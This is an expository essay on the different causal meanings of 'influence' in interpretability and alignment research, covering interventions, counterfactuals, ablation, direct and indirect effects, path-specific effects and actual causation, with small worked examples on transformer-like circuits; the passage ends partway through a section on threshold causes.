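# What "influence" means: distinguishing causal relations in machine learning and AI alignment

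## Neural networks as causal models

Causal influence is a central notion in machine learning research and in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, its weights, which training has adjusted. Researchers routinely describe such programs in causal terms, but they use the word "influence" for quite different relations, and an experiment that detects one of them can miss another. Four ordinary sentences give an idea of the range:

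- "This neuron influences the output." Would the output change if someone set the neuron to another value during a run?
- "This training example influenced the model." Would training without the example have produced a different model?
- "This reason influenced the answer." A language model writes out some reasoning and then an answer. Would a different reason have led to a different answer, or did both come from something earlier in the computation?
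- "This AI has an incentive to influence its users." Would the system score better on its own objective if its actions changed what users think or do? This can be true before any user has changed at all.

Each question is about what would happen if something were different, but doesn't specify exactly what changes and what stays the same. Causal models are the standard tool for specifying both.

### Variables, interventions and counterfactuals

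A causal model is a set of variables with equations that give the value of each variable in terms of others. In the vocabulary of *Causal Models* (2018), an encyclopedia entry on the subject, variables that get their values from outside the model are exogenous, and variables that get them from the equations are endogenous. A stock example, which the companion entry *Causation and Manipulability* also uses, has three variables: air pressure, a barometer and a storm. Let P = 1 when the pressure drops, B = 1 when the barometer needle falls and S = 1 when a storm comes. Suppose that a drop in pressure always moves the needle, and that it brings a storm if the air is moist enough, a background condition U = 1. The equations are:

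B = P

S = P × U

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = x). Clamping the needle at its normal reading, do(B = 0), replaces B = P with B = 0. The equation for S does not contain B, so this does not affect the storm. Preventing the pressure drop, do(P = 0), would prevent both the storm and the needle's movement.

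A counterfactual concerns one particular occasion. Suppose the needle fell yesterday and a storm came, and we want to know whether the storm would have come if someone had clamped the needle. We first infer the background from what happened. Since a storm came, P = 1 and U = 1. We then replace the equation for B with B = 0 and solve the equations again with the same P and U, which gives S = 1 × 1 = 1. The storm would have come anyway, so it did not counterfactually depend on the needle.

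### A transformer written as equations

Most language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at each position in the text. Later work credits this view of the transformer to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

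The model then passes the stream through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to it. First come the attention heads. A head reads the stream at the current position and at earlier ones, and adds a vector to the current position, so heads are the parts that move information from one token to another. Then comes an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network of neurons that reads and writes at a single position. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) writes these steps out in order to show where an experimenter can edit them. With r for the stream entering a layer, m for the stream after the heads and r′ for the stream leaving the layer, they are:

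m = r + (sum of the heads' outputs)

r′ = m + MLP(m)

After the last layer, a transformation converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the program draws the next token from them.

These equations form a causal model whose variables are the activations, meaning the values that heads, neurons and the stream take during a run. Because each component adds its output to a shared total, that output can affect any later component, including ones many layers away, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Pure addition is a simplification, since real transformers also rescale the stream, which makes a component's effect depend somewhat on what else the stream contains. Researchers also have some choice about what to count as one variable. In a study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters,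 *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) treated each head at each token position as a separate variable, but each MLP at a position as a single one. It suggested that individual neurons would be a better unit for future work.

Neural networks are easier to study causally than most systems, because a researcher who has the weights and code has every equation in the causal model. The exogenous variables are the prompt, the weights and the random numbers used in sampling. The researcher can save all of them, so there is no unmeasured common cause outside the model, and can then set any activation to any value and run the computation again. An epidemiologist, by contrast, has to infer the equations that connect a drug to recovery, and cannot put the same patient through the same week twice.

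Researchers can have a network's equations without understanding them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, where computation happens, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables a model uses. The code has no variable labeled "the user is asking for something dangerous". If the network computes such a variable, researchers have to find it among the activations, and that search causes much of the difficulty discussed in later sections.

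### Three levels of causal question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns which things tend to occur together, intervention concerns what happens if somebody changes something, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened on a given occasion if things had gone differently. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to language models, using refusal of harmful requests as their example.

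In the weather model, questions at different levels can have different numerical answers. Suppose the pressure drops on 30% of days and, independently, the air is moist enough on 80%. The three weather questions below all concern a needle at its normal reading.

| Level | Weather question | Chance of a storm | Question about refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How often do storms come on days when the needle reads normal? | 0 | Do activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? |
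| Intervention | How often would storms come if someone clamped the needle at normal every day? | 0.24 | Does setting these activations to a chosen value change how often the model refuses? |
| Counterfactual | The needle fell and a storm came. Would it have come had someone clamped the needle? | 1 | The model complied with this harmful prompt. Which change in activations would have made it refuse? |

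Observing the needle at normal gives a storm probability of 0, because the needle stays at normal only when the pressure does. Clamping the needle leaves the probability at its ordinary value, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The counterfactual probability is 1, because both causes must have been present for yesterday's storm to occur.

Evidence at one level generally does not settle questions at the next. When an association fails to predict the effect of an intervention, the reason is usually a common cause. For example, a layer's activations may predict refusal perfectly because an earlier layer detected the danger and passed the result both through this layer and around it. Changing this layer might then have no effect on refusal. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models,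 observational data do not determine the answers to interventional and counterfactual questions.

The difference between interventions and counterfactuals is less familiar. For example, a model that answers yes or no might have an activation X that is 0 or 1 and a fair random bit U. One version of the model answers yes exactly when U = 1, and another does so exactly when U = X. An experimenter who sets X and counts the answers will find that about half are yes in both versions, whatever the value of X, so counting can't distinguish the versions however many runs there are. But the versions differ in their counterfactuals. If a single run with X = 1 ended in yes, then U = 1 in either version. Had X been 0 in that run, the first version would still have answered yes, but the second would have answered no.

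Language models have this ambiguity only in the random draw of the next token. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues resolve it in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) by assuming that the program adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest sum. Given a sentence that a model has already produced, they infer which random numbers could have led to it, alter the model, and generate again with the same numbers. The result is the sentence the altered model would have written on that occasion. This result depends on the assumed form of randomness, which they defend by its simplicity and by precedent in research on human choice.

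They used the method to check how precise some common edits are. For each edit, they generated 500 sentences from the openings of Wikipedia sentences, which should be unrelated to the edit. MEMIT, which rewrites one fact by making a small change to MLP weights, was the most precise method, but it still altered these sentences by an edit distance of 10–15%. In another test, they compared a base model with a version trained to follow instructions, and a weightlifter in the original text became a squash player in the counterfactual.

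Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable in practice, which seems too pessimistic for raw activations and logits. Computing the logits involves no randomness, so rerunning a prompt with one activation changed gives the counterfactual for that prompt. Their doubt is much more justified for claims about a concept such as honesty, because nobody knows which change to the activations would reduce honesty and leave the run otherwise the same. It also applies to averages, since an edit that raised refusal on half the prompts and lowered it equally on the other half would have an average effect of zero.

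The wording of published claims often blurs the levels. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read more strongly than their methods supported. They assigned levels largely by each claim's verb, such as "encodes" or "mediates". Some researchers may use these verbs loosely, so the figure is better read as a measure of ambiguous language than of false findings.

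### Ablation

The simplest intervention on a network is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or another neutral value. In Pearl's notation, zeroing an attention head with output h is do(h = 0). Later components then run as usual on the altered activations. If the network's output changes, the head made a difference to it.

The measured effect of a component can depend heavily on what replaces its output. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit for "Paris" on some prompt and everything else adds 1, for a total of 4. Suppose also, for simplicity, that no later component reacts to the head. Zeroing the head lowers the logit to 1. But if the head adds 2.5 on average across many prompts, replacing its output with that average lowers the logit only to 3.5. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the head's whole contribution, while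 the second measures how much its contribution on this prompt exceeds its average. The head may also never output zero on real text, in which case zeroing it gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training, and some of the change in output may reflect their reaction to that input.

Ablating a component can change a behaviour even if the component is not its sole mechanism, since other components may be just as important. The output can also stay the same even if the component normally contributes to it, because another component may be able to perform the same function.

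### Why interventions suit networks

Interpretability research mostly assumes a view of causation that the philosopher James Woodward developed in detail: X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. The difficulty is in specifying what counts as an intervention. *Causation and Manipulability* sets out four conditions. The intervention must completely control X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Giving patients a drug can break this condition if simply being treated makes them feel better. Nothing that causes the intervention may affect Y by such a route either, and the other causes of Y must stay as they were.

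Older accounts handle networks less well. On a regularity theory, c causes e if c comes just before e, next to it, and events like c are always followed by events like e. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, repeats Thomas Reid's objection that the original form of this theory would make night the cause of day. Transformers contain many similar regularities that aren't causal. For example, two heads in neighbouring layers may both respond to question marks, one always just before the other, even though the later head's weights prevent the earlier head's output from affecting it. Setting the earlier head's output to zero would show that it doesn't cause the later head's response.

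Process theories instead require a continuous physical process that carries energy, momentum or some other conserved quantity from cause to effect. They have trouble accounting for absences as causes, such as a gardener's failure to water a plant, and such causes are common in neural networks. For example, one neuron may raise a logit only by suppressing a second neuron that would have lowered it. Intervening on the first neuron reveals this effect, even though nothing like a push travels from it to the logit. Energy is also a poor guide to what a computation depends on, since a chip can use energy to multiply an activation by zero. Kistler thinks that processes help explain causation between particular events, while causal models describe causation between types of event. That division may be right for billiard balls, but a network's equations already describe each individual run.

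Woodward's account defines causes in terms of interventions and interventions in causal terms, so it cannot reduce causation to anything simpler. This matters little for a network's activations, because the code shows which variables feed into which. It becomes a practical problem when researchers want to intervene on something the code does not list. Ravfogel and colleagues, for example, used MEMIT to edit the language model GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They then took 75 sentences that placed the museum in Paris and generated their counterfactuals, only 54.6% of which put it in Rome. Other details also changed. A sentence in which Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. The counterfactual sentences fit two explanations of the new founder. The edit may have reached the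 founder by a route that bypassed the location, which would make it a faulty intervention on the location. Or the model may associate Rome with popes, in which case the new founder is a genuine effect of the new city.

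## Total, direct and indirect effects

An intervention on one variable can reach an outcome by several routes, and the change in the outcome combines the effects of all of them. In a standard example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, birth control pills produce a chemical in the blood that raises the risk of thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which raises that risk too. A trial that compared women on the pill with women off it would measure the combined effect of both routes, which could be an increase, a decrease or no change in risk.

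The same thing happens in a neural network whenever one component affects another on the way to the output. Suppose a component A has a backup B, which becomes active when A is not, as some attention heads in real language models do. Let y be the logit of the correct token:

B = 1.5 × (1 − A)

y = 2A + B

On the original run A = 1. An experimenter can then do three different things:

| Run | A | B | y |
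|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Switch A off and let B respond | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Switch A off and hold B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave A on and set B to 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Compared with the original run, switching A off has a total effect of −0.5 on the output, a direct effect of −2 and an indirect effect of +1.5.

### The definitions

The general definitions come from epidemiology and computer science. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland (1992) worked on separating the effect of an exposure from the part that passes through an intermediate variable, and called one of their quantities the "pure" direct effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, kept the definition but renamed the quantity the "natural" direct effect.

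Write y(a) for the output under do(A = a), B(a) for the value B takes under that intervention, and y(a, b) for the output when the experimenter sets both variables. For a change in A from a to a′:

- Total effect: TE(a → a′) = y(a′) − y(a). B responds as it normally would.
- Controlled direct effect: CDE(a → a′; b) = y(a′, b) − y(a, b). The experimenter holds B at the same chosen value b in both runs.
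- Natural direct effect: NDE(a → a′) = y(a′, B(a)) − y(a). A changes, but B keeps the value it had before the change.
- Natural indirect effect: NIE(a → a′) = y(a, B(a′)) − y(a). A stays as it was, but B takes the value it would have had after the change.

For a population of patients or a set of prompts, researchers take the average of each quantity.

The controlled and natural direct effects agree in the example, since switching A off lowers y by 2 at any fixed B, but they can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero, because aspirin is held at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. The controlled direct effect with aspirin held at a normal dose is positive. An adviser deciding whether to recommend aspirin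 to everyone on the drug needs the controlled effect, while a manufacturer who wants to remove the side effect that leads patients to take aspirin needs the natural one.

There is no controlled indirect effect. Holding B fixed blocks the route through B, but the direct route has no variable to hold fixed. The natural indirect effect avoids this problem by keeping A unchanged and giving B the value it would have had if A had changed.

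The effects are related by an identity:

TE(a → a′) = NDE(a → a′) − NIE(a′ → a)

To see why, suppose we make the change in two steps. We first change A but keep B at its old value, which alters the output by NDE(a → a′). Then, with A at its new value, we let B move to its new value. This second step reverses the one that NIE(a′ → a) measures, so the identity subtracts NIE(a′ → a). In the example, NIE(0 → 1) is −1.5, because returning B to 0 while A is off lowers y from 1.5 to 0. The total effect is therefore −2 − (−1.5) = −0.5. Robins and Greenland called the effect of the second step the total indirect effect. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014) note in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* that, with this definition, the pure direct effect and the total indirect effect always sum to the total effect.

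### What each number suggests about A

A researcher who knew only the total effect, −0.5, would probably consider A a minor component, since the model keeps three quarters of its output without it. The total effect is the right number for deciding whether to delete A, but it is badly misleading about the original run. The direct effect, −2, describes that run correctly, because B was at 0 and A supplied the entire output.

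The indirect effect is +1.5 because A keeps B inactive, and B would otherwise add to the logit. On its own, this effect would suggest that A works against the correct answer, which is partly true. Taken with the direct effect, it shows that the network compensates for losing A, with B recovering 1.5 of the 2 units lost.

When direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, it is better to report the effects themselves than the fraction of the total effect that is direct. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe using the pure direct effect to calculate this fraction for a trial in which an anti-smoking programme reduces heart attacks, partly by preventing high blood pressure. Dividing the direct effect by the total effect gives the share of the benefit that does not involve blood pressure. The calculation makes sense there because the direct and indirect effects both reduce heart attacks. For component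 A, the direct effect is −2 and the total effect is −0.5, so the same calculation would make 400% of the effect direct and −300% indirect.

The direct effect also tends to be more stable. Pearl points out that the pill's direct effect on thrombosis does not depend on marital status or on anything else that affects a woman's chance of pregnancy, whereas its total effect does. Likewise, if further training removed B from the network, A's total effect would change from −0.5 to −2 while its direct effect stayed the same.

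The direct effect depends on which mediators the researcher lists. Weinberger notes in *Path-Specific Effects* that "direct" and "indirect" are relative to a model. Someone who had never noticed B would draw a single arrow from A to y and report a direct effect of −0.5. Measuring the direct effect can also give later components unfamiliar inputs, just as zeroing a head can. In the example, A and B are never both 0 unless somebody intervenes.

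### Measuring natural effects

Natural effects are hard to measure in people. To find a drug's natural direct effect, researchers would have to give each patient the drug and exactly as much aspirin as that patient would have taken without it, an amount nobody can observe while the patient is on the drug. Robins and Greenland showed that randomizing the exposure does not solve this, even in a crossover trial, where each participant receives both conditions at different times. Separating the direct and indirect effects requires special assumptions, and one of Pearl's is that what happens under one treatment is independent of what happens under another. Richardson and Rotnitzky object that no randomized experiment could check this, even in principle.

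This difficulty does not arise in a neural network. The experimenter runs the prompt once, saves B's value, then runs the prompt again with A switched off and the saved value of B inserted. This gives y(a′, B(a)) for that prompt and requires no assumption about independence.

The saved value has to come from the same prompt, though. Suppose B is 0 on half of a set of prompts and 2 on the other half, and A affects the output only when B is above 1.5. If B is held at its own value on each prompt, A has a direct effect on half of them, but if B is held at its average of 1, A has no direct effect on any. Holding B at its average measures a controlled direct effect, and a researcher who mistook this for the natural direct effect would wrongly conclude that A has no direct effect.

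Richardson and Rotnitzky describe another approach, which does not intervene on the mediator and considers only cases where it would have the same value with or without the treatment. For a network, this would mean selecting prompts on which switching A off does not change B. This avoids unnatural combinations of activations, but such prompts may not exist. The example has none, because B always responds to A.

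### When routes interact

In the example, the direct and indirect effects of switching A off add up to the total effect: −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. Pearl shows that this holds in linear models, where reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect. It can fail when the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

Suppose that a later component ignores B whenever A is active, so that the output becomes:

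y = 2A + (1 − A) × B

The original run still gives 2 and switching A off still gives 1.5, so the total effect is −0.5, as before. The direct effect is also unchanged at −2. But the natural indirect effect is now 0, because raising B to 1.5 while A is on doesn't change the output. The direct and indirect effects therefore add up to −2, not −0.5. The identity still holds because it subtracts the indirect effect of the reverse change. With A off, returning B to 0 lowers the output by 1.5, so the total effect is −2 − (−1.5) = −0.5.

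The missing 1.5 arises only when A is off and B is on, so it does not belong to either route alone. Which route it is credited to depends on whether A or B changes first. If A changes first, the direct step contributes −2 and the indirect step +1.5. If B changes first, the indirect step contributes 0 and the direct step −0.5. Both orders give the correct total of −0.5.

Weinberger concludes that in a model with interactions, a cause has no single direct effect that holds whatever the mediator's value. It has a direct effect only for a particular change from a particular starting point. A woman who doesn't take the pill might ask what taking it would do to her if her chance of pregnancy stayed as it is now. A woman who takes it might ask what stopping would do if her chance of pregnancy stayed at its present, lower level. These two effects need not be equal and opposite.

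This matters for transformers because interactions occur throughout them. Attention heads multiply some activations by others, and MLP neurons respond nonlinearly to the sum of their inputs. A claim that 70% of a behaviour passes through some route is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the starting run and which components were changed first.

### Path-specific effects

Real networks have far more than two routes, and a researcher may want to isolate the effect through one of them. Pearl defines a path-specific effect by first choosing which links in the causal model to include. Each variable then receives the new values of its inputs over the included links and the old values over the others. The resulting change in the outcome is the effect through the included links.

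To see how this works, return to the original additive example and add a component C, which reads both A and B and contributes to the output:

C = A + 0.4B

y = 2A + B + C

With A on, B is 0, C is 1 and y is 3. With A off, B is 1.5, C is 0.6 and y is 2.1, a total effect of −0.9. To find the effect that goes from A to B, then to C, then to y, let B respond to the loss of A and pass its new value of 1.5 to C. C still receives the old value of A, so C = 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. The output receives this new value of C but the old values of A and B, so y = 2 + 0 + 1.6 = 3.6. The path-specific effect is 3.6 − 3 = +0.6. The same procedure gives the other routes:

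| Route from A to the output | Effect of switching A off |
|---|---|
| Directly | −2 |
| Through B only | +1.5 |
| Through C only | −1 |
| Through B and then C | +0.6 |
| All routes together | −0.9 |

The calculation for the path through B and then C uses two values of B at once, 1.5 for C and 0 for the output. An ordinary intervention on B cannot do this, because it gives every later component the same value of B. Pearl therefore describes path-specific effects in terms of switching off paths instead of fixing variables.

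*Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, in most settings, researchers cannot identify effects along selected paths from population data if a variable on an included path from the cause affects the outcome through both an included and an excluded path. B is such a variable here. In a network, however, an experimenter can edit the input to each component separately, sending one value of B to C and another to the output. AI safety researchers have also used path-specific effects to write objectives that give an agent no credit for results it obtains by certain routes, such as changing what its users want.

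### Two meanings of "indirect effect" in interpretability

Interpretability papers often report a component's "indirect effect", a phrase that is easy to misread. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. The researcher runs a model on an original prompt and on an altered one, then repeats the original run with one component's activation replaced by its activation from the altered run. The survey calls the resulting change in output the component's indirect effect.

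The name makes sense if the prompt is treated as the cause. The prompt stays the same while the component takes the value it would have had under a different prompt, which is the definition of the natural indirect effect of the prompt through that component. But if the component is treated as the cause, the same number is its total effect on the output, because the experimenter has changed the component's value and let everything downstream respond.

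The backup example shows how much confusion this can cause. Suppose the prompt sets a variable X, that A = X, and that X also reaches the output by a route that avoids A:

y = 2A + B + 3X

The original prompt has X = 1 and gives an output of 5. The altered prompt has X = 0 and gives 1.5, so the total effect of changing the prompt is −3.5. Now keep X = 1 and patch in A = 0. B rises to 1.5 and the output is 4.5. Three quantities are now easy to mix up:

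| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Indirect effect of the prompt on the output through A | −0.5 |
| Total effect of A on the output | −0.5 |
| Indirect effect of A on the output through B | +1.5 |

A reader who sees that "the indirect effect of A" is −0.5 could reasonably take this to mean the effect of A through later components, which has the opposite sign. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls the result of patching a component *a* "the indirect effect" of *a* on *y*. This wording is especially ambiguous because it leaves out the prompt, the one variable whose effect is indirect.

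Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues also use the term when the replacement activation is zero or an average, where it fits even less well. There may be no prompt that would give the component that value, in which case the result isn't the indirect effect of any change of prompt. It is still the total effect of setting the component to that value. Papers could avoid the problem by naming the cause, outcome and mediator each time, as in "the indirect effect of the prompt on the logit through head A".

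### Total and contributing causes

Direct and indirect effects can also cancel exactly. Suppose the backup is stronger, so that B = 2 × (1 − A) and again y = 2A + B. The output is then 2 whether A is on or off. Switching A off has a direct effect of −2, an indirect effect of +2 and a total effect of zero.

A seems to have something to do with the output, even though changing A does not change it. *Causation and Manipulability* resolves this with a distinction that Woodward developed. A variable is a total cause of an outcome if some intervention on it changes the outcome. It is a direct cause if some intervention on it changes the outcome while separate interventions hold all the other variables fixed at some values. The definition of a contributing cause extends this test to any particular route, including routes with intermediate variables. In the cancelling network, A is not a total cause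 of y but is a contributing cause, both directly and through B.

Hitchcock made a related distinction in *A Tale of Two Effects* (2001). In *Of Humean Bondage* (2003) he went further, arguing that philosophers should stop looking for "the" causal relation and describe the many ways events can depend on one another. Others doubted that effects along separate routes exist. According to Weinberger, Ellery Eells accepted that the pill affects both pregnancy and the blood chemical, and that each of these affects thrombosis. But Eells denied that there is any population in which the pill is causally relevant to thrombosis in two ways. He thought that what would happen to women whose chance of pregnancy the pill did not change was irrelevant to women whose chance it did change.

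Weinberger replies that the direct effect concerns the same woman, with the same causal relations, under a combination of values that would not normally occur. This seems right, and it is even clearer for a network. The equations for A, B and y stay the same when an experimenter holds B at 0, and the experiment shows how y depends directly on A's output. Eells's doubt is more convincing as a warning against using the direct effect to predict the network's ordinary behaviour, which includes B's response.

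Being a contributing cause is a weak condition, however. It requires only that changing the cause would change the outcome for some fixed values of the other variables, and those values may never occur in practice. Weinberger criticizes Hitchcock's account on similar grounds, because it defines direct effects by holding mediators fixed without specifying which values matter. In a large network, almost every component would qualify as a contributing cause of almost every output. The concept helps explain why a zero total effect does not rule out a component as a cause, but it does not measure how important the component is.

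Because effects can cancel, an outcome may not depend on an earlier event even when each step in the chain between them depends on the one before. Mueller illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it. The boulder both endangers the hiker and prompts the action that removes the danger, much as switching A off both lowers the output and activates B. Attribution graphs, which trace influence between parts of a model on a single run, can contain paths that cancel in the same way.

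A search that keeps only components with a large total effect on the output will miss such causes, and it can also miss the early steps of a computation. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. An earlier study of how the model continues numbered lists had found a feature in an attention layer that promotes the next item. The study kept only features that affected the final prediction, and it found nothing feeding into this one. When Mueller ran the same search with that feature's activation as the outcome, he found a chain of earlier features that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. This is a single case, and he labelled the features by hand. He also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the text he used more than how the model counts.

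*Causation and Manipulability* describes a more targeted test for a suspected backup, using genes as the example. If a second gene takes over when the first one fails, geneticists can inactivate the second gene and vary the first to see whether the trait changes. They can then inactivate the first gene and vary the second. In the cancelling network, switching A off by itself doesn't change the output, but switching it off while holding B at 0 lowers the output from 2 to 0. Switching B off while holding A at 0 also lowers the output from 2 to 0.

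## Necessary, sufficient and actual causes

Total and direct effects measure how much an outcome changes under an intervention. People often also want to know which events caused one particular outcome, such as a network's refusal of one prompt. Philosophers call this actual causation. The obvious test, which lawyers call the but-for test, is whether the outcome would have happened without the event. It works in most ordinary cases, but it fails when a backup cause would have produced the same outcome.

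### Counterfactual dependence and redundant causes

In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on counterfactual dependence. An event E counterfactually depends on an event C if E would not have occurred had C not occurred. On Lewis's account, C causes E if a chain of events leads from C to E and each event after C depends on the one before, so an effect need not depend directly on its cause.

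Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, the rocks hit at the same instant, and either rock would have shattered it. In this case of overdetermination, the shattering does not depend on either throw alone, because the other was enough. In his 2000 paper *Causation as Influence*, Lewis declined to use such cases to test theories of causation, because it is unclear whether to call each throw a cause or only the two together.

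In a case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the broken glass a moment later. The shattering still does not depend on Suzy's throw, yet nearly everyone agrees that her throw was a cause and Billy's was not, so the but-for test gives the wrong answer. A simple sufficiency test, which counts every member of a sufficient set of conditions as a cause, also fails because Billy's throw belongs to such a set.

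Lewis's chains handle some cases of preemption. If Billy lowers his arm when he sees Suzy throw, from that moment the shattering depends on Suzy's rock being in the air, which depends on her throw. But if Billy also throws, and his rock is still in the air when Suzy's hits the bottle, no such intermediate event exists, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle even if Suzy's had vanished halfway.

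### When chains of dependence break

Because Lewis defined causation by chains, it is transitive on his account: if C causes D and D causes E, then C causes E. Dependence itself is not transitive, as Hall's example of the hiker and the boulder showed. To write the example as equations, let R = 1 if the boulder falls, D = 1 if the hiker ducks and S = 1 if he survives. He ducks exactly when the boulder falls, and he dies only if it falls and he doesn't duck:

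D = R

S = (NOT R) OR D

| Case | R | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No boulder | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boulder, but the hiker is kept from ducking | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same outcome, so the chain of dependence breaks. Halpern and Pearl give a medical example in *Causes and Explanations*. A doctor treats Billy on Monday and therefore doesn't treat him on Tuesday, when a second dose would have killed him. Monday's treatment causes the doctor not to treat Billy on Tuesday, which causes Billy to be alive on Wednesday. But Monday's treatment does not cause him to be alive, since he would have been alive without it too.

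The computer scientist Joseph Halpern looked for natural conditions under which such chains are safe in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*. For but-for causes, two conditions are enough together:

- Every route from C to E goes through D.
- Changing C can give D any of its possible values.

Since E depends on D, some value of D would change E, and some change to C gives D that value. Because C affects E only through D, E then changes. The hiker example fails this last condition, because the boulder affects his survival directly as well as through his ducking. *Why so? or Why no?* (2009) reports a similar result: under a related definition, causation is transitive when the middle variable is the only connection between the other two.

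In a transformer, the condition that every route from the first component to the output passes through the second rarely holds when the second is a single head or neuron, because the residual stream carries each component's output past the components that follow. The condition does hold for the entire stream between two layers, taken at every position at once, but then the other condition fails, because no single earlier component can set the whole stream to every possible value. So a researcher who shows that one component affects a second, and that the second affects the output, still has to test the first one's effect on the output.

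### Halpern's definition of actual cause

Halpern and Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005 to deal with a counterexample. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revised it again and made it simpler. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

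- AC1: X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
- AC2: There is a set W of other variables, possibly empty, and an alternative value x′ such that the outcome would not occur if someone set X to x′ and held every variable in W at its actual value.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

AC1 rules out causes and effects that never happened. AC3 removes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

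AC2 is the but-for test, except that it also allows other variables to be held at their actual values. Halpern allows this because people who blame Suzy and not Billy point to what actually happened: her rock hit the bottle and his didn't. If "Billy's rock hits" is held at its actual value of 0, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw. Holding variables at their actual values can't make the shattering depend on Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whatever he does.

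The 2001 and 2005 versions also allow W to take values it did not actually have, subject to further restrictions, so more events count as causes. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin decides not to poison it. Under the earlier versions, the antidote is a cause of the man's survival because it would have saved him if the coffee had been poisoned. Under the modified definition, the antidote is not a cause by itself, but the antidote and the assassin's decision together are.

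### Two binary circuits

The definition is easy to run on small circuits. In the OR circuit, A and B are both on and y = A OR B. In the backup circuit, A is on and B fires only if A is off:

B = NOT A

y = A OR B

| Circuit | y in the original run | A off, B free to respond | A off, B held at its original value | A and B both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

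In the OR circuit, switching A off leaves y at 1 whether or not the experimenter holds B at 1, so A = 1 fails AC2 and is not a cause by itself. The same goes for B = 1. Switching both off changes y, but switching off only one does not, so the pair is a cause. Halpern calls each member part of a cause and suggests that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes.

In the backup circuit, ablating A leaves y at 1 because B comes on. If B is held off, as it was in the original run, ablating A changes y to 0, so A = 1 meets AC2 and is an actual cause of y = 1. B = 0 is not a cause, since turning B on leaves y at 1. The circuit has the same structure as the preemption case, with A corresponding to Suzy's rock hitting the bottle and B to Billy's rock hitting it.

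The AC2 test here, switching A off with B held at its original value, measures A's natural direct effect, which is −1 even though A's total effect is 0. In a larger network, AC2 allows an experimenter to hold any subset of the other variables at their original values, so it also covers effects along indirect routes. The requirements for an actual cause are stricter than those for a contributing cause, because the fixed values must be the ones that occurred. In the OR circuit, A is a contributing cause because y depends on it when B is held at 0, but A alone is not an actual cause because B was 1. Mueller has argued that interpretability experiments face the same problems with redundancy and broken chains.

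The NESS test leads to a different verdict on the OR circuit. Under this test, an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. A = 1 is sufficient for y = 1 by itself, so A is a cause, and so is B. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) compares several sufficiency-based definitions with those of Halpern and Pearl and recommends one of the former as a replacement. The disagreement matters little if a researcher reports the whole pattern of interventions in the table, but a list of single-component "causes" would omit both A and B under Halpern's definition.

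### Thresholds and large groups

Whether something counts as an actual cause can also depend on where a threshold lies. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and company B dumps 60, and the fish die:

| Amount needed to kill the fish | Actual cause |
|---|---|
| 120 kg | Each company by itself |
| 80 kg | Company A only |
| 50 kg | The two companies together |

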